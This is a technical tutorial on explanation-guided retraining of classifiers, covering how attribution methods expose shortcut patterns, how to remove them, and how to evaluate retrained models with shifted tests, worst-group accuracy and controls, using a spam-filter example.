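# Explanation-Guided Retraining: Removing the Patterns a Classifier Relies On and Testing the Result

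## What explanation-guided retraining is and how its result is judged

Explanation-guided retraining is a procedure for correcting a classifier, a program that learns from examples with known answers to sort inputs into categories. The developer trains the classifier, then uses an explanation method to find which parts of the input drive its predictions. The developer decides which of those parts should not matter, changes the training data so that they no longer help predict the answer, and trains the classifier again. Comparing the old and new models on data held out from training then shows whether the change helped.

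Explanation-guided retraining is used because a classifier can give correct answers by relying on patterns that don't hold in new data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, it could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

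*IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier survey's list of four things a developer can use explanations to alter: the training data, the intermediate features inside the network, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) and the gradient (the signal by which training adjusts the model). Altering the loss is closest to retraining on changed data. It penalises a model for relying on features that someone has marked irrelevant. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes the aim as a model that is accurate and whose rules also generalise well and agree with what experts know.

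### The terms, with a spam filter as the example

A spam filter is a classifier with two labels, spam and legitimate. Each word of a message is a feature, meaning one element of the input. In a photograph the features would be pixels, and in a table of patients they would be columns such as age or blood pressure. A pattern is a feature, or a combination of features, that recurs across many examples and that a person can recognise, such as the word "invoice", the phrase "confirm your … password" with anything in the gap, or a patch of grass in a photograph. The definition requires that a person can recognise the pattern because the numbers a model computes with are often unreadable. For the same reason, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain predictions in units a person can recognise, such as the presence or absence of a word or of a patch of similar pixels,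 whatever the model uses internally.

An attribution is a score for each feature of one input that measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. "Sneeze" and "headache" get positive scores, and "no fatigue" gets a negative one because it counts against flu. Since attributions describe only one input, a developer who wants to learn what a classifier relies on in general has to collect them over many inputs and see which patterns repeatedly get high scores.

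Some of those patterns are relevant to the label because of what the task is about. A message that asks for a password is suspicious wherever it comes from, so the request is a core pattern, one that should keep predicting spam in new settings. Now suppose that most of the spam in the training data came through one free mail service, which adds an advertising footer to every message. The footer predicts spam in the training data, but only because of where the messages came from, so it is a shortcut, or spurious pattern. The standard example from photographs is the cow on grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe how a network can appear to classify cows perfectly well and then fail on a cow at the beach, because it relied heavily on the grass.

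Whether a pattern is core or a shortcut depends on the task and on where the classifier will be used, so it can't be determined from the training data alone. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a small network had to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by location. A person would have used shape, but both rules fit the training pictures equally well. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller.

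### The loop

The developer first trains the filter on the original messages and keeps this model as the baseline for all later comparisons. The developer then uses an explanation method to produce attributions for a sample of messages, and gathers the high-scoring features into a list of patterns. In this example, the list might include the password request, the footer, a few product names and some odd formatting. Someone who knows about mail picks the patterns that should no longer influence the filter.

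The developer then breaks the link between the chosen pattern and the label. For the footer, this could mean deleting it from every message, pasting it into messages at random, or adding counterexamples, which are copies of training messages with the footer changed and the label kept. Next, the developer trains a new model on the changed data, with the same settings as before, and compares it with the old one. If the comparison looks good, the developer can repeat the process, since removing one pattern often exposes another. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three such rounds, in which paid online workers with no training in machine learning marked words for deletion, and tested the retrained classifiers on websites not used in training.

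Most of this is routine engineering. The hard steps are choosing which patterns to remove and interpreting the comparison. A small calculation shows how much the choice depends on the interpretation.

### Three cases in numbers

Suppose half of all messages are spam and the filter has only two cues, the footer and the password request. In the training data, the footer appears in 95% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, so it is right 95% of the time. The request appears in 85% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail, so it is right 85% of the time. The two cues are independent given the label, which means that within either spam or legitimate mail, knowing whether a message has the footer doesn't help predict whether it has the request.

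Out of 10,000 training messages, both cues then point to the correct label in 8,075 (0.95 × 0.85 of them). Only the footer is right in 1,425, only the request in 425, and neither in 75. The cues disagree in 1,850 messages, and the footer is right in 1,425 of those, or 77%, so the best possible classifier for these data follows the footer whenever they disagree. When the cues agree, following the footer gives the same answer as following both. The best classifier therefore makes no use of the request, even though the request is right 85% of the time. With balanced classes and two independent cues of this kind, the best classifier always uses only the stronger cue.

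In case A, the filter is deployed at a company where spammers and customers are equally likely to use the free mail service. The footer now predicts the label correctly 50% of the time, and the request still does so 85% of the time. The original filter scores 95% on held-out data from the training source and 50% in deployment. If the developer removes the footer from the data and retrains, the new filter can use only the request, and it scores 85% in both settings.

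Case B swaps the strengths of the two patterns. The request predicts the correct label 95% of the time in both training and deployment, while the footer does so 85% of the time in training and 50% in deployment. The original filter relies on the request and scores 95% in both settings. Suppose the developer sees high attributions on the request, mistakes it for a quirk of the data and removes it. The retrained filter then relies on the footer, and scores 85% on data from the training source and 50% in deployment.

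Case C is the same as case A, except that every message with the footer also has a certain tag in its header, and no other message has that tag. Removing the footer leaves the filter's scores at 95% and 50%, because the tag supplies the same information. A developer who didn't know about the tag might conclude that the footer had never mattered.

| Case | Pattern removed | Accuracy on data from the training source | Accuracy in deployment | Accuracy in the worst group |
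|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the shortcut, which was the stronger cue | 95% → 85% | 50% → 85% | 0% → 85% |
| B | the core pattern, which was the stronger cue | 95% → 85% | 95% → 50% | 95% → 0% |
| C | one of two identical shortcuts | 95% → 95% | 50% → 50% | 0% → 0% |

(The last column splits the messages into four groups, by label and by presence of the footer, and gives the accuracy in whichever group fares worst.)

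On data from the training source, accuracy drops from 95% to 85% in both case A, where the developer makes exactly the right correction, and case B, where the developer ruins a sound classifier. Such a drop is therefore not evidence for or against a correction. A developer who rejected every correction that lowered this accuracy would reject case A along with case B, and would accept case C, which accomplishes nothing.

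The example is idealised. Real inputs contain thousands of partly overlapping patterns, and training does not always reach the best possible classifier. But cases similar to case C do occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon, trained on past human decisions, that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other items, such as the name of an all-women college. Ross and colleagues created an artificial set of small coloured images in which either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, completely separated the classes. Their network consistently learned the corner rule, and when they discouraged it from using the corners, it switched to the top row.

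### Choosing the held-out data

Since the same fall in accuracy can mean opposite things, the developer has to decide what to measure before removing anything. Deciding early also guards against choosing only the favorable results afterward. With several test sets, subgroups and runs to choose from, almost any correction will look good on at least one of them.

The in-distribution test comes first in most projects because it needs no new data. It uses a random portion of the original data, set aside before training, which contains the same shortcuts. The test shows how much the correction lowers the score when conditions stay as they were, and a collapse in the score usually means that something went wrong in the retraining. But it cannot distinguish between classifiers that reach the same score by different rules. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately produced such classifiers. They added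 ten artificial features to product reviews, each appearing in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. They then repeatedly trained pairs of models, keeping those whose scores were within 0.1% of each other on the validation data and at least 5% apart on the test data. This proves that such pairs exist but doesn't show that they are common. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) argues that they are very common. It calls a training procedure "underspecified" if it could return many different models with equally good in-distribution results, and it reports signs of this in every application examined, from medical images to language.

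A shifted test, which uses held-out data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label or predicts the opposite one, breaks the tie. It corresponds to the deployment column in the table above. There are roughly two ways to get one. The developer can build it, by collecting messages from another source or by adding and removing the footer, or can select existing examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. D'Amour and colleagues add a finer test, which they call a contrastive evaluation, that changes one thing in a single input and checks whether the output changes. For the spam filter, that means running each message with and without the footer. If the answers differ, the filter still uses the footer.

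Researchers often use another public dataset for the same task as a shifted test. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this practice in question answering, where a model must find the answer to a question inside a passage. They ranked models trained on one dataset, SQuAD, by accuracy on five other datasets, and then by how heavily the models relied on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation data into examples that the shortcut solves and examples that it does not, and computed how much lower accuracy was on the second group.

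Plain SQuAD validation accuracy agreed with the shortcut ranking at 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Accuracy on two of the other datasets agreed at only 0.25 and 0.09, so those "harder" tests were much worse guides than the ordinary one. This is partly because datasets share shortcuts. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, another of the five datasets, relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as heavily as a SQuAD model did. Similarly, a new mailbox is not a shifted test if the footer is as informative there as in the old one, even if the new mailbox looks very different. The splitting method avoids this problem, but only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

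A correction may also look successful on one shifted test and fail on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tracked their accuracy on seven outside datasets during training. After subtracting what in-distribution accuracy predicted, they checked whether doing better than expected on one outside dataset went with doing better on another. Sometimes it did, but accuracy on the same two datasets could move together for one model and in opposite directions for another. Their largest OPT model, trained on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. A correction aimed at one shortcut therefore needs a test that breaks that shortcut. Tests that break other likely shortcuts help check whether the model has swapped one for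 another, as happened in case C, where the filter switched from the footer to the header tag.

### Worst-group accuracy

An average over all test data can hide a total failure on a small part of it. The messages in case A fall into four groups: spam with the footer, spam without it, legitimate mail with it and legitimate mail without it. Of 10,000 messages from the training source, 9,500 are in the two groups where the footer predicts the correct label. The original filter classifies all of these correctly and all of the other 500 incorrectly. Worst-group accuracy is usually defined as the lowest accuracy in any group, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). In case A it is 0% for the original filter and 85% for the corrected one. In case B it falls from 95% to 0%. Because worst-group accuracy does not weight groups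 by size, it distinguishes the two cases even on data from the training source, provided someone has recorded which messages carry the footer and the small groups contain enough messages for a reliable estimate.

The best-known real counterpart of case A is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In the test data, each kind of bird is split equally between the two backgrounds. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On celebrity portraits, where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

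The Waterbirds test photographs are balanced, so Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training data. Their 97.3% average therefore estimates in-distribution performance. An unweighted average over the same photographs would have estimated performance under shift, so the meaning of "average" depends on the weighting. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports more recent runs of standard training, with accuracies of 64.9% in the worst group, with a spread of 1.5 points, and 90.7% on average. In a harsher version of the dataset, labelled 100% instead of 95%, worst-group accuracy fell to 46.4%, with a spread of 6.9 points.

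Many reported improvements come with none of this. Apicella and colleagues, for instance, feed explanations back into training and report gains for three network designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which are standard collections of small photographs with test images much like the training images. These in-distribution gains may well be real, but they don't show whether the networks came to rely more on core patterns or made better use of shortcuts.

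### Controls: random removal, matched size and repeated runs

If results on the shifted test improve after the footer is removed, the footer's removal may be the reason. But deleting words of any kind could also help, by acting as a mild disturbance that keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. The random-removal control tests this second explanation by deleting the same amount of randomly chosen material, retraining, and running the same tests. The control should match the number of deletions and the number of messages they touch, not just the number of patterns on the list, because the footer occurs in half of all messages and a word picked at random from the vocabulary probably occurs in a handful. The random draw should also be repeated, in case one selection happens to include something important.

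Only the improvement over the control counts as the gain from the choice of pattern. In case A, the randomly thinned filter would still rely on the footer and score about 50% in deployment, so the choice of pattern accounts for the full 35 points. If that filter had scored 60%, the choice would account for only 25. A related practice evaluates explanation methods by removing the features they rank highest and retraining. *GANMEX* (2020) describes this practice as removing the same number of pixels from every image.

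Some corrections drop or add whole examples, so they need a control with the same dataset size. One way to make the footer useless in case A is to keep equal numbers of messages from all four groups. The smallest groups have 250 messages each, so this leaves 1,000 out of 10,000. If the retrained filter does worse than hoped, the cause may be the loss of nine tenths of the data. The fair comparison is with a filter trained on 1,000 messages drawn at random, which keep the footer as predictive as before. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), a study of training on small subsets, also uses random selection as its baseline. Balancing the groups can remove an even larger share of a real dataset. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 photographs, so equal groups would leave 224 of 4,795. When the correction adds counterexamples,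 the control needs the same number of extra messages with no change made to the footer.

Cutting the training data drastically can still work well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), a method that only subsampled the data by group came within 1.7 points, on average, of a training method designed to minimise the worst group's loss. Where the shortcut is known and labelled, an explanation-guided correction should also beat, or at least match, this simple baseline.

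Test results also depend on chance, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which a number called the seed determines. These choices often have little effect on in-distribution accuracy but can affect accuracy on shifted tests much more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs, varying only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. In-distribution accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs designed so that a model would fail if it assumed that a sentence follows from another whenever it uses the same words. On the simplest of these pairs ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

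D'Amour and colleagues saw the same thing in images. The accuracy of fifty copies of one network, differing only in their seed, had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Comparing original and corrected models therefore requires several seeds per arm, including the controls. If the standard deviation between seeds on the shifted test is 10 points, then with five seeds per arm the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 6 points (10 × √(2/5)), and an apparent gain of 10 points is not yet convincing. Twenty seeds per arm reduce the standard error to about 3 points.

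Training many models and keeping the best does not help either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller BERT model 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The top 15% of models on validation data beat the average on test data by only 0.09%. Researchers should report the average and spread over seeds.

### Why the usual validation set cannot tune the correction

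Developers usually choose the settings of a training procedure using a validation set, which is data kept out of both training and the final test. Corrections also have settings, such as how many patterns to remove, how thoroughly to remove them, and when to stop training. If the validation set contains the same shortcut as the training data, choosing the settings that give the highest overall validation accuracy will tend to undo the correction.

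Suppose the developer of the spam filter in case A weakens the footer by reassigning it at random in a fraction *s* of the training messages. The footer is then right with frequency 0.95(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s* = 0.95 − 0.45*s*. The password request is right with frequency 0.85, so the best classifier follows the footer until *s* reaches about 22%, and the retrained filter behaves just like the old one until it switches to the request at that point. On unaltered validation data, every setting below 22% scores 95% and every setting above it scores 85%, so a developer who picks the highest validation accuracy will always pick a correction too weak to have any effect. In deployment, the same settings score 50% and 85%.

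Ross and colleagues warn that validation accuracy may be a poor guide when training and validation data contain the same misleading pattern, and they set the strength of their own correction by a rule of thumb that doesn't use validation accuracy. In *Simple data balancing*, all the methods compared did worse when the experimenters selected models by average validation accuracy. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) reports that a model unlearning a shortcut spends many rounds of training improving on the examples where the shortcut misleads, while getting worse on the far more numerous ones where it works. Average validation accuracy can therefore fall for a time, and a common rule that ends training when this average stops rising would stop it before the model had finished improving on the examples where the shortcut misleads.

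The usual remedy is to select the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data whose groups are known. This can work even if the validation set is as skewed as the training set, but the minority groups are then tiny. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their validation photographs for this reason, and caution that tuning on a skewed set would be harder and noisier. With the training proportions, a validation set of their size (about 1,200 photographs) would have held about 14 waterbirds on land, and each would have changed the group's accuracy by 7 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used one validation set with only two minority examples, and points out that a long search over settings may find a model that gets both right by chance.

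A developer who has no group labels can try to infer the groups. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) does this with a deliberately biased model. The method sorts the validation examples into cells by true label and the biased model's prediction. It then averages the accuracies of the cells, so that rare cells count as much as common ones. In case A, a biased model whose predictions follow the footer would produce the four groups above. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) divides the validation data into inferred "environments" with different mixtures of groups and selects models by their performance in the worst environment.

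Both devices need a validation set that contains some examples where the shortcut fails. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes the same limit for detecting shortcuts: when the held-out data share the model's bias, informative errors, such as missed spam without the footer or legitimate mail flagged because of it, become rare. If there are no such examples, dividing the data differently won't produce them, so the developer has to collect or construct some. The developer can use some of these for tuning but must set the rest aside until the final comparison, because a shifted test already used to choose settings will overstate the chosen model's performance.

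## Finding the patterns the classifier relies on most

Once the test sets are fixed, the developer can look for the patterns the baseline model relies on. The first step is to compute attributions for individual inputs.

### Scoring the features of one input

Below, f(x) is the number the model outputs for one class, such as spam, given input x, and xᵢ is the i-th feature of x.

The input gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the attribution that takes the least compute. It measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes slightly. Computing it takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which produces the derivatives for all features at once. In *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) keep the gradient's sign to distinguish evidence for the class (positive) from evidence against it (negative). A common variant multiplies the gradient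 by the feature's value, because in a linear model a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value.

A gradient can mislead because it describes only small changes around the input. Many classifiers turn a raw score z into a probability p with an S-shaped function whose slope is p(1 − p). At the decision boundary, where p is 0.5, the slope is 0.25. When the spam filter gives a probability of 99.75%, the slope is about 0.0025, so all the gradients shrink a hundredfold on the messages with the strongest evidence. Differentiating z instead of p avoids this problem, but a network can also have flat regions inside it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero,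 so x gets no credit for the output even though it is the only feature.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that carries no signal, to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, the developer computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line and takes the mean. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a single gradient. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The mean is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output. Exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), so if the computed scores don't, the developer can use more points.

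The main weakness of integrated gradients is the baseline, which is usually a black image for photographs and all-zero inputs for text. Any feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline a black logo gets no credit even if it identifies the class. The choice of a straight line also matters. For example, when the output is the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the first feature all the credit, while a related method that averages over different orders of adding the features gives each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that their method is the only one to satisfy certain reasonable requirements, but other researchers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the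 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since supplied four sets of requirements that single it out within a class of methods.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the output, but without a path. It passes the output score back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. This again takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute the same function can get different LRP scores if their internal structure differs. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless found LRP much more informative than plain gradients in one test, in which they zeroed 150 columns of the classifier's internal numerical representation of restaurant and business reviews. On positive reviews,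 accuracy fell to 2.1% when they zeroed the columns with the highest LRP scores, but stayed at 96.4% when they used gradient scores and at 92.7% when they picked columns at random. On negative reviews, zeroing the columns selected by either method reduced accuracy no more than zeroing random ones.

In occlusion, the developer removes feature i and records the change in the classifier's output, f(x) − f(x without i). This requires no derivatives. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies the method to photographs by covering one region after another with a grey square. Each removal requires a forward pass, so testing every word in a 200-word message takes 201 passes, including one for the intact message.

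Removing one pattern at a time fails when another can take its place. Suppose the spam filter flags any message that has either the footer or the header tag from case C. If a message has both, deleting one leaves the other, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar failure in decision trees, where removing single words often had no effect on the prediction. Removing a word also disturbs the phrases around it, as Xiong and colleagues point out, so part of the change in the prediction may be due to the neighbouring words.

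Occluding words can also produce a message unlike anything in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To occlude the word, the developer replaces it with the mask token, a placeholder that never occurred in that training. The model hasn't learned how to classify the placeholder, so its output depends largely on the starting weights and other settings. The attribution compares the model's outputs for the real word and the placeholder, so it also depends on these arbitrary factors.

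How the developer removes words therefore matters. Hase and colleagues deleted the same random words in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked the network from attending to the deleted words. Replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did on a set of film reviews. A more thorough fix is to add copies of the training texts with most words randomly removed. This lowered ordinary test accuracy by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. But it also changes the model, so a developer who uses it should train both the original and the corrected classifier this way.

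### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes many features at once and fits a linear model to the results. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy z and record f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original x and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
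4. Choose at most K words and fit a linear model g that minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ records which words are still present.

The coefficients of g are the attributions. In the footer-or-tag example, weighting all four combinations of present and absent cues equally would give each cue a coefficient of ½, whereas occlusion gave each a score of zero.

LIME works with any classifier because it uses only the outputs, but each explanation takes thousands of forward passes. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and around ten minutes to explain a large image network's classification of one photograph. Like occluded inputs, the copies are unlike the model's training data. The linear fit can also be poor if the model's behaviour is far from linear near the input. The explanation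 can refer only to the building blocks it starts with, so no set of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". In a test on classifiers that used at most ten known words per prediction, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

Explanation methods are harder to test on larger networks, because nobody knows which words the model actually relies on. Hase and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words and measured the drop in the model's confidence, allowing every method about 1,000 passes through the model. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the average drop was 82 points for LIME, 34 for integrated gradients, and 87 for random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one. LIME beat random search on most of the other datasets by this measure. But when they kept only the selected words and measured how well the prediction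 was preserved, LIME did worse than random search in nine of ten comparisons. A high score is therefore a good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on a word, but weak evidence of the word's exact rank.

### Heatmaps for images

Grad-CAM is a cheap way to locate the evidence in a photograph. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers contain feature maps, grids that record where in the picture a learned detector responds. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer and compute a weight for each map Aᵏ by averaging the gradient of the class score y over all Z positions in the grid:

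αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and then heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues report heatmaps very similar to those from occlusion, with orders of magnitude less computation. The main drawback is low resolution. In the networks they used, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so a small hospital token on an X-ray may share a cell with the lung tissue next to it. The ReLU also discards evidence against the class, and the map shows where the evidence lies but not whether the network responded to colour, texture or shape.

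Sundararajan and colleagues warn against judging heatmaps by how well they match boxes that people have drawn around the objects, since the surroundings may also contribute to a prediction. When the aim is to find shortcuts, a heatmap that covers the grass and misses the animal in a photo of a cow may be correct.

### Combining scores by word and choosing what to read

The simplest way to score words across the whole dataset is to average each word's attribution over the texts that contain it. This can rank rare words too highly, since a name that occurs once can top the list because of one message. Summing the attributions instead gives common words an advantage. With either method, positive and negative scores can cancel, which hides words that push the prediction in opposite directions in different contexts. Ribeiro and colleagues use Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|), where Wᵢⱼ is the attribution of word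 j in text i. The absolute values prevent cancellation, and the square root reduces the advantage of very common words.

A ranked list lacks context, so the developer also needs to read some examples with their explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% held-out accuracy, and found high scores on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Someone who sees those words in a post immediately recognises them as parts of the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of these were about atheism.

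Their procedure for choosing which examples to show, SP-LIME, is designed to select up to B texts whose explanations cover as many important words as possible. The value of a set of texts is the sum of Iⱼ over all words in their explanations, with each word counted once. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm repeatedly adds the text that increases the value most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

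Suppose the importance scores are 3 for the footer, 2 for the password request, 1.5 for a product name and 1 for "invoice". One explanation contains the footer and the request, another the footer and "invoice", and a third only the product name. The algorithm picks the first, whose scores add up to 5. The second would now add only 1, because the footer is already covered, so it picks the third, which adds 1.5. In the retraining experiment with paid workers, those who saw texts the algorithm chose removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 for those who saw random texts. The procedure cannot be applied directly to photographs, because a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

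### From a clinical sentence to a rule

A list of single words leaves out context that changes their meaning, such as the "no" in "no signs of infection". *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020) instead summarises a neural text classifier as a list of if-then rules about skipgrams, which are phrases that may have gaps. The researchers tested the method on artificial patient records assembled from sentences in real clinical notes. They labelled a record septic if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation without negating them, so they knew which rule a good classifier should have learned.

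When a network classifies a record containing "No signs of infection were found" as non-septic, the gradient gives many scores per word, because the network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Sushil and colleagues reduce these scores to one by multiplying each number in the embedding by its gradient and adding up the products. On one network, the highest-scoring words matched 50.2% of the words that had determined the label, compared with 33.5% for adding up the gradients alone and 38.2% for adding up their squares.

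Suppose, for illustration, that the resulting scores are 0.6 for "no", 0.1 for "signs", 0 for "of" and 0.5 for "infection". A skipgram may contain up to four words and skip up to two, and its score is the mean of its words' scores. The unbroken phrase "no signs of infection" scores 0.3, while the skipgram "no … infection" scores 0.55 because it skips the two low-scoring words. This skipgram also matches "no evidence of infection" and "no sign of infection", so it recurs in many records.

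The method keeps the 50 skipgrams with the largest absolute scores in each record, and then the 5,000 with the largest totals across the training set. It reduces each score to one of five levels: strongly positive, weakly positive, strongly negative, weakly negative, or absent. A standard rule learner then produces the decision list from these levels, using the network's predictions in place of the true labels.

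For the most accurate network, one rule predicts sepsis if "hyperglycemia", "infection" and "altered" (from "altered mental status") have strongly positive scores and several skipgrams, including "no infection", are absent. The rule covers 17,466 training records and matches the network's prediction on all of them. It does not apply to the record in the example, which contains "no … infection". When Sushil and colleagues allowed only single words, one rule treated a strongly positive score for "no" as a sign of a non-septic record, without showing what the "no" negated.

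### Measuring whether the rules match the model

Fidelity measures how closely the rules match the model's predictions, rather than the true labels, on data the rule learner has not seen. Percentage agreement is misleading when one class is rare. If a network classifies 10% of patients as septic, a single rule that classifies everyone as non-septic agrees with it 90% of the time. Sushil and colleagues therefore use the macro-F1 score. For each class, they compute the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the rules' assignments to that class that match the network's) and recall (the share of the network's assignments to that class that the rules reproduce), then average over the classes. The single rule scores about 0.95 for non-septic and 0 for septic, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

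| Classifier | Rules from | Fidelity | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, with discharge notes | skipgram attributions | 97.9% | 16 |
| Sepsis, with discharge notes | presence of skipgrams | 61.7% | 825 |
| Sepsis, without discharge notes | skipgram attributions | 77.3% | 196 |
| Film reviews | skipgram attributions | 80.2% | 87 |
| Film reviews | Anchors, an existing rule method | 70.3% | 10 |

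The large gap in the first two rows suggests that gradients add information that the text alone does not supply. But part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the scores measure support for whichever class the network predicted. A strongly positive score on "hyperglycemia", a sign of inflammation, is therefore already evidence that the network predicted septic. Rules based only on the presence of words don't use this evidence. A developer who plans to delete a phrase should check that its presence alone helps predict the network's output.

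Rules can also have high fidelity to a poor model. The sepsis classifier with discharge notes had a macro-F1 of only 0.68 against the true diagnoses, yet the rules reproduced its output almost perfectly. The first rule looked for the phrase "sepsis major surgical", so the network was largely picking up notes that already named the diagnosis. Sushil and colleagues suggest removing such mentions before retraining. When fidelity is only 77.3%, the rules miss a good part of what the network does, and a developer who works from them may overlook important patterns.

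### Clustering heatmaps

Averaging does not work for pixels, because the same object appears in different places from one image to the next. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) show in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that averaging the heatmaps for many images of ships just highlights the centre of the picture. Their alternative, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts the heatmaps into groups, each of which may reflect a different way of recognising the class.

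The developer first computes an LRP heatmap for every image of the class and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. The developer then computes the similarity of each pair of neighbouring heatmaps, for example as sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), and collects the values in a matrix S. The number of groups can be estimated from the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where D is the diagonal matrix of S's row sums. Each well-separated group contributes an eigenvalue near zero, so a jump after the fourth smallest eigenvalue suggests four groups. A person then looks at examples from each group and decides what they have in common.

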